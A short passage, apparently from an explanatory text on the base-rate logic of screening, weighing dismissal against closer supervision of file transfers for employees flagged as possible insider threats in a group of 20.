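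Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Dismissing someone who was flagged would usually punish an innocent person. Supervising their file transfers more closely for a time would do much less harm, and in a group of 20 the company could do this for everyone, flagged or not.
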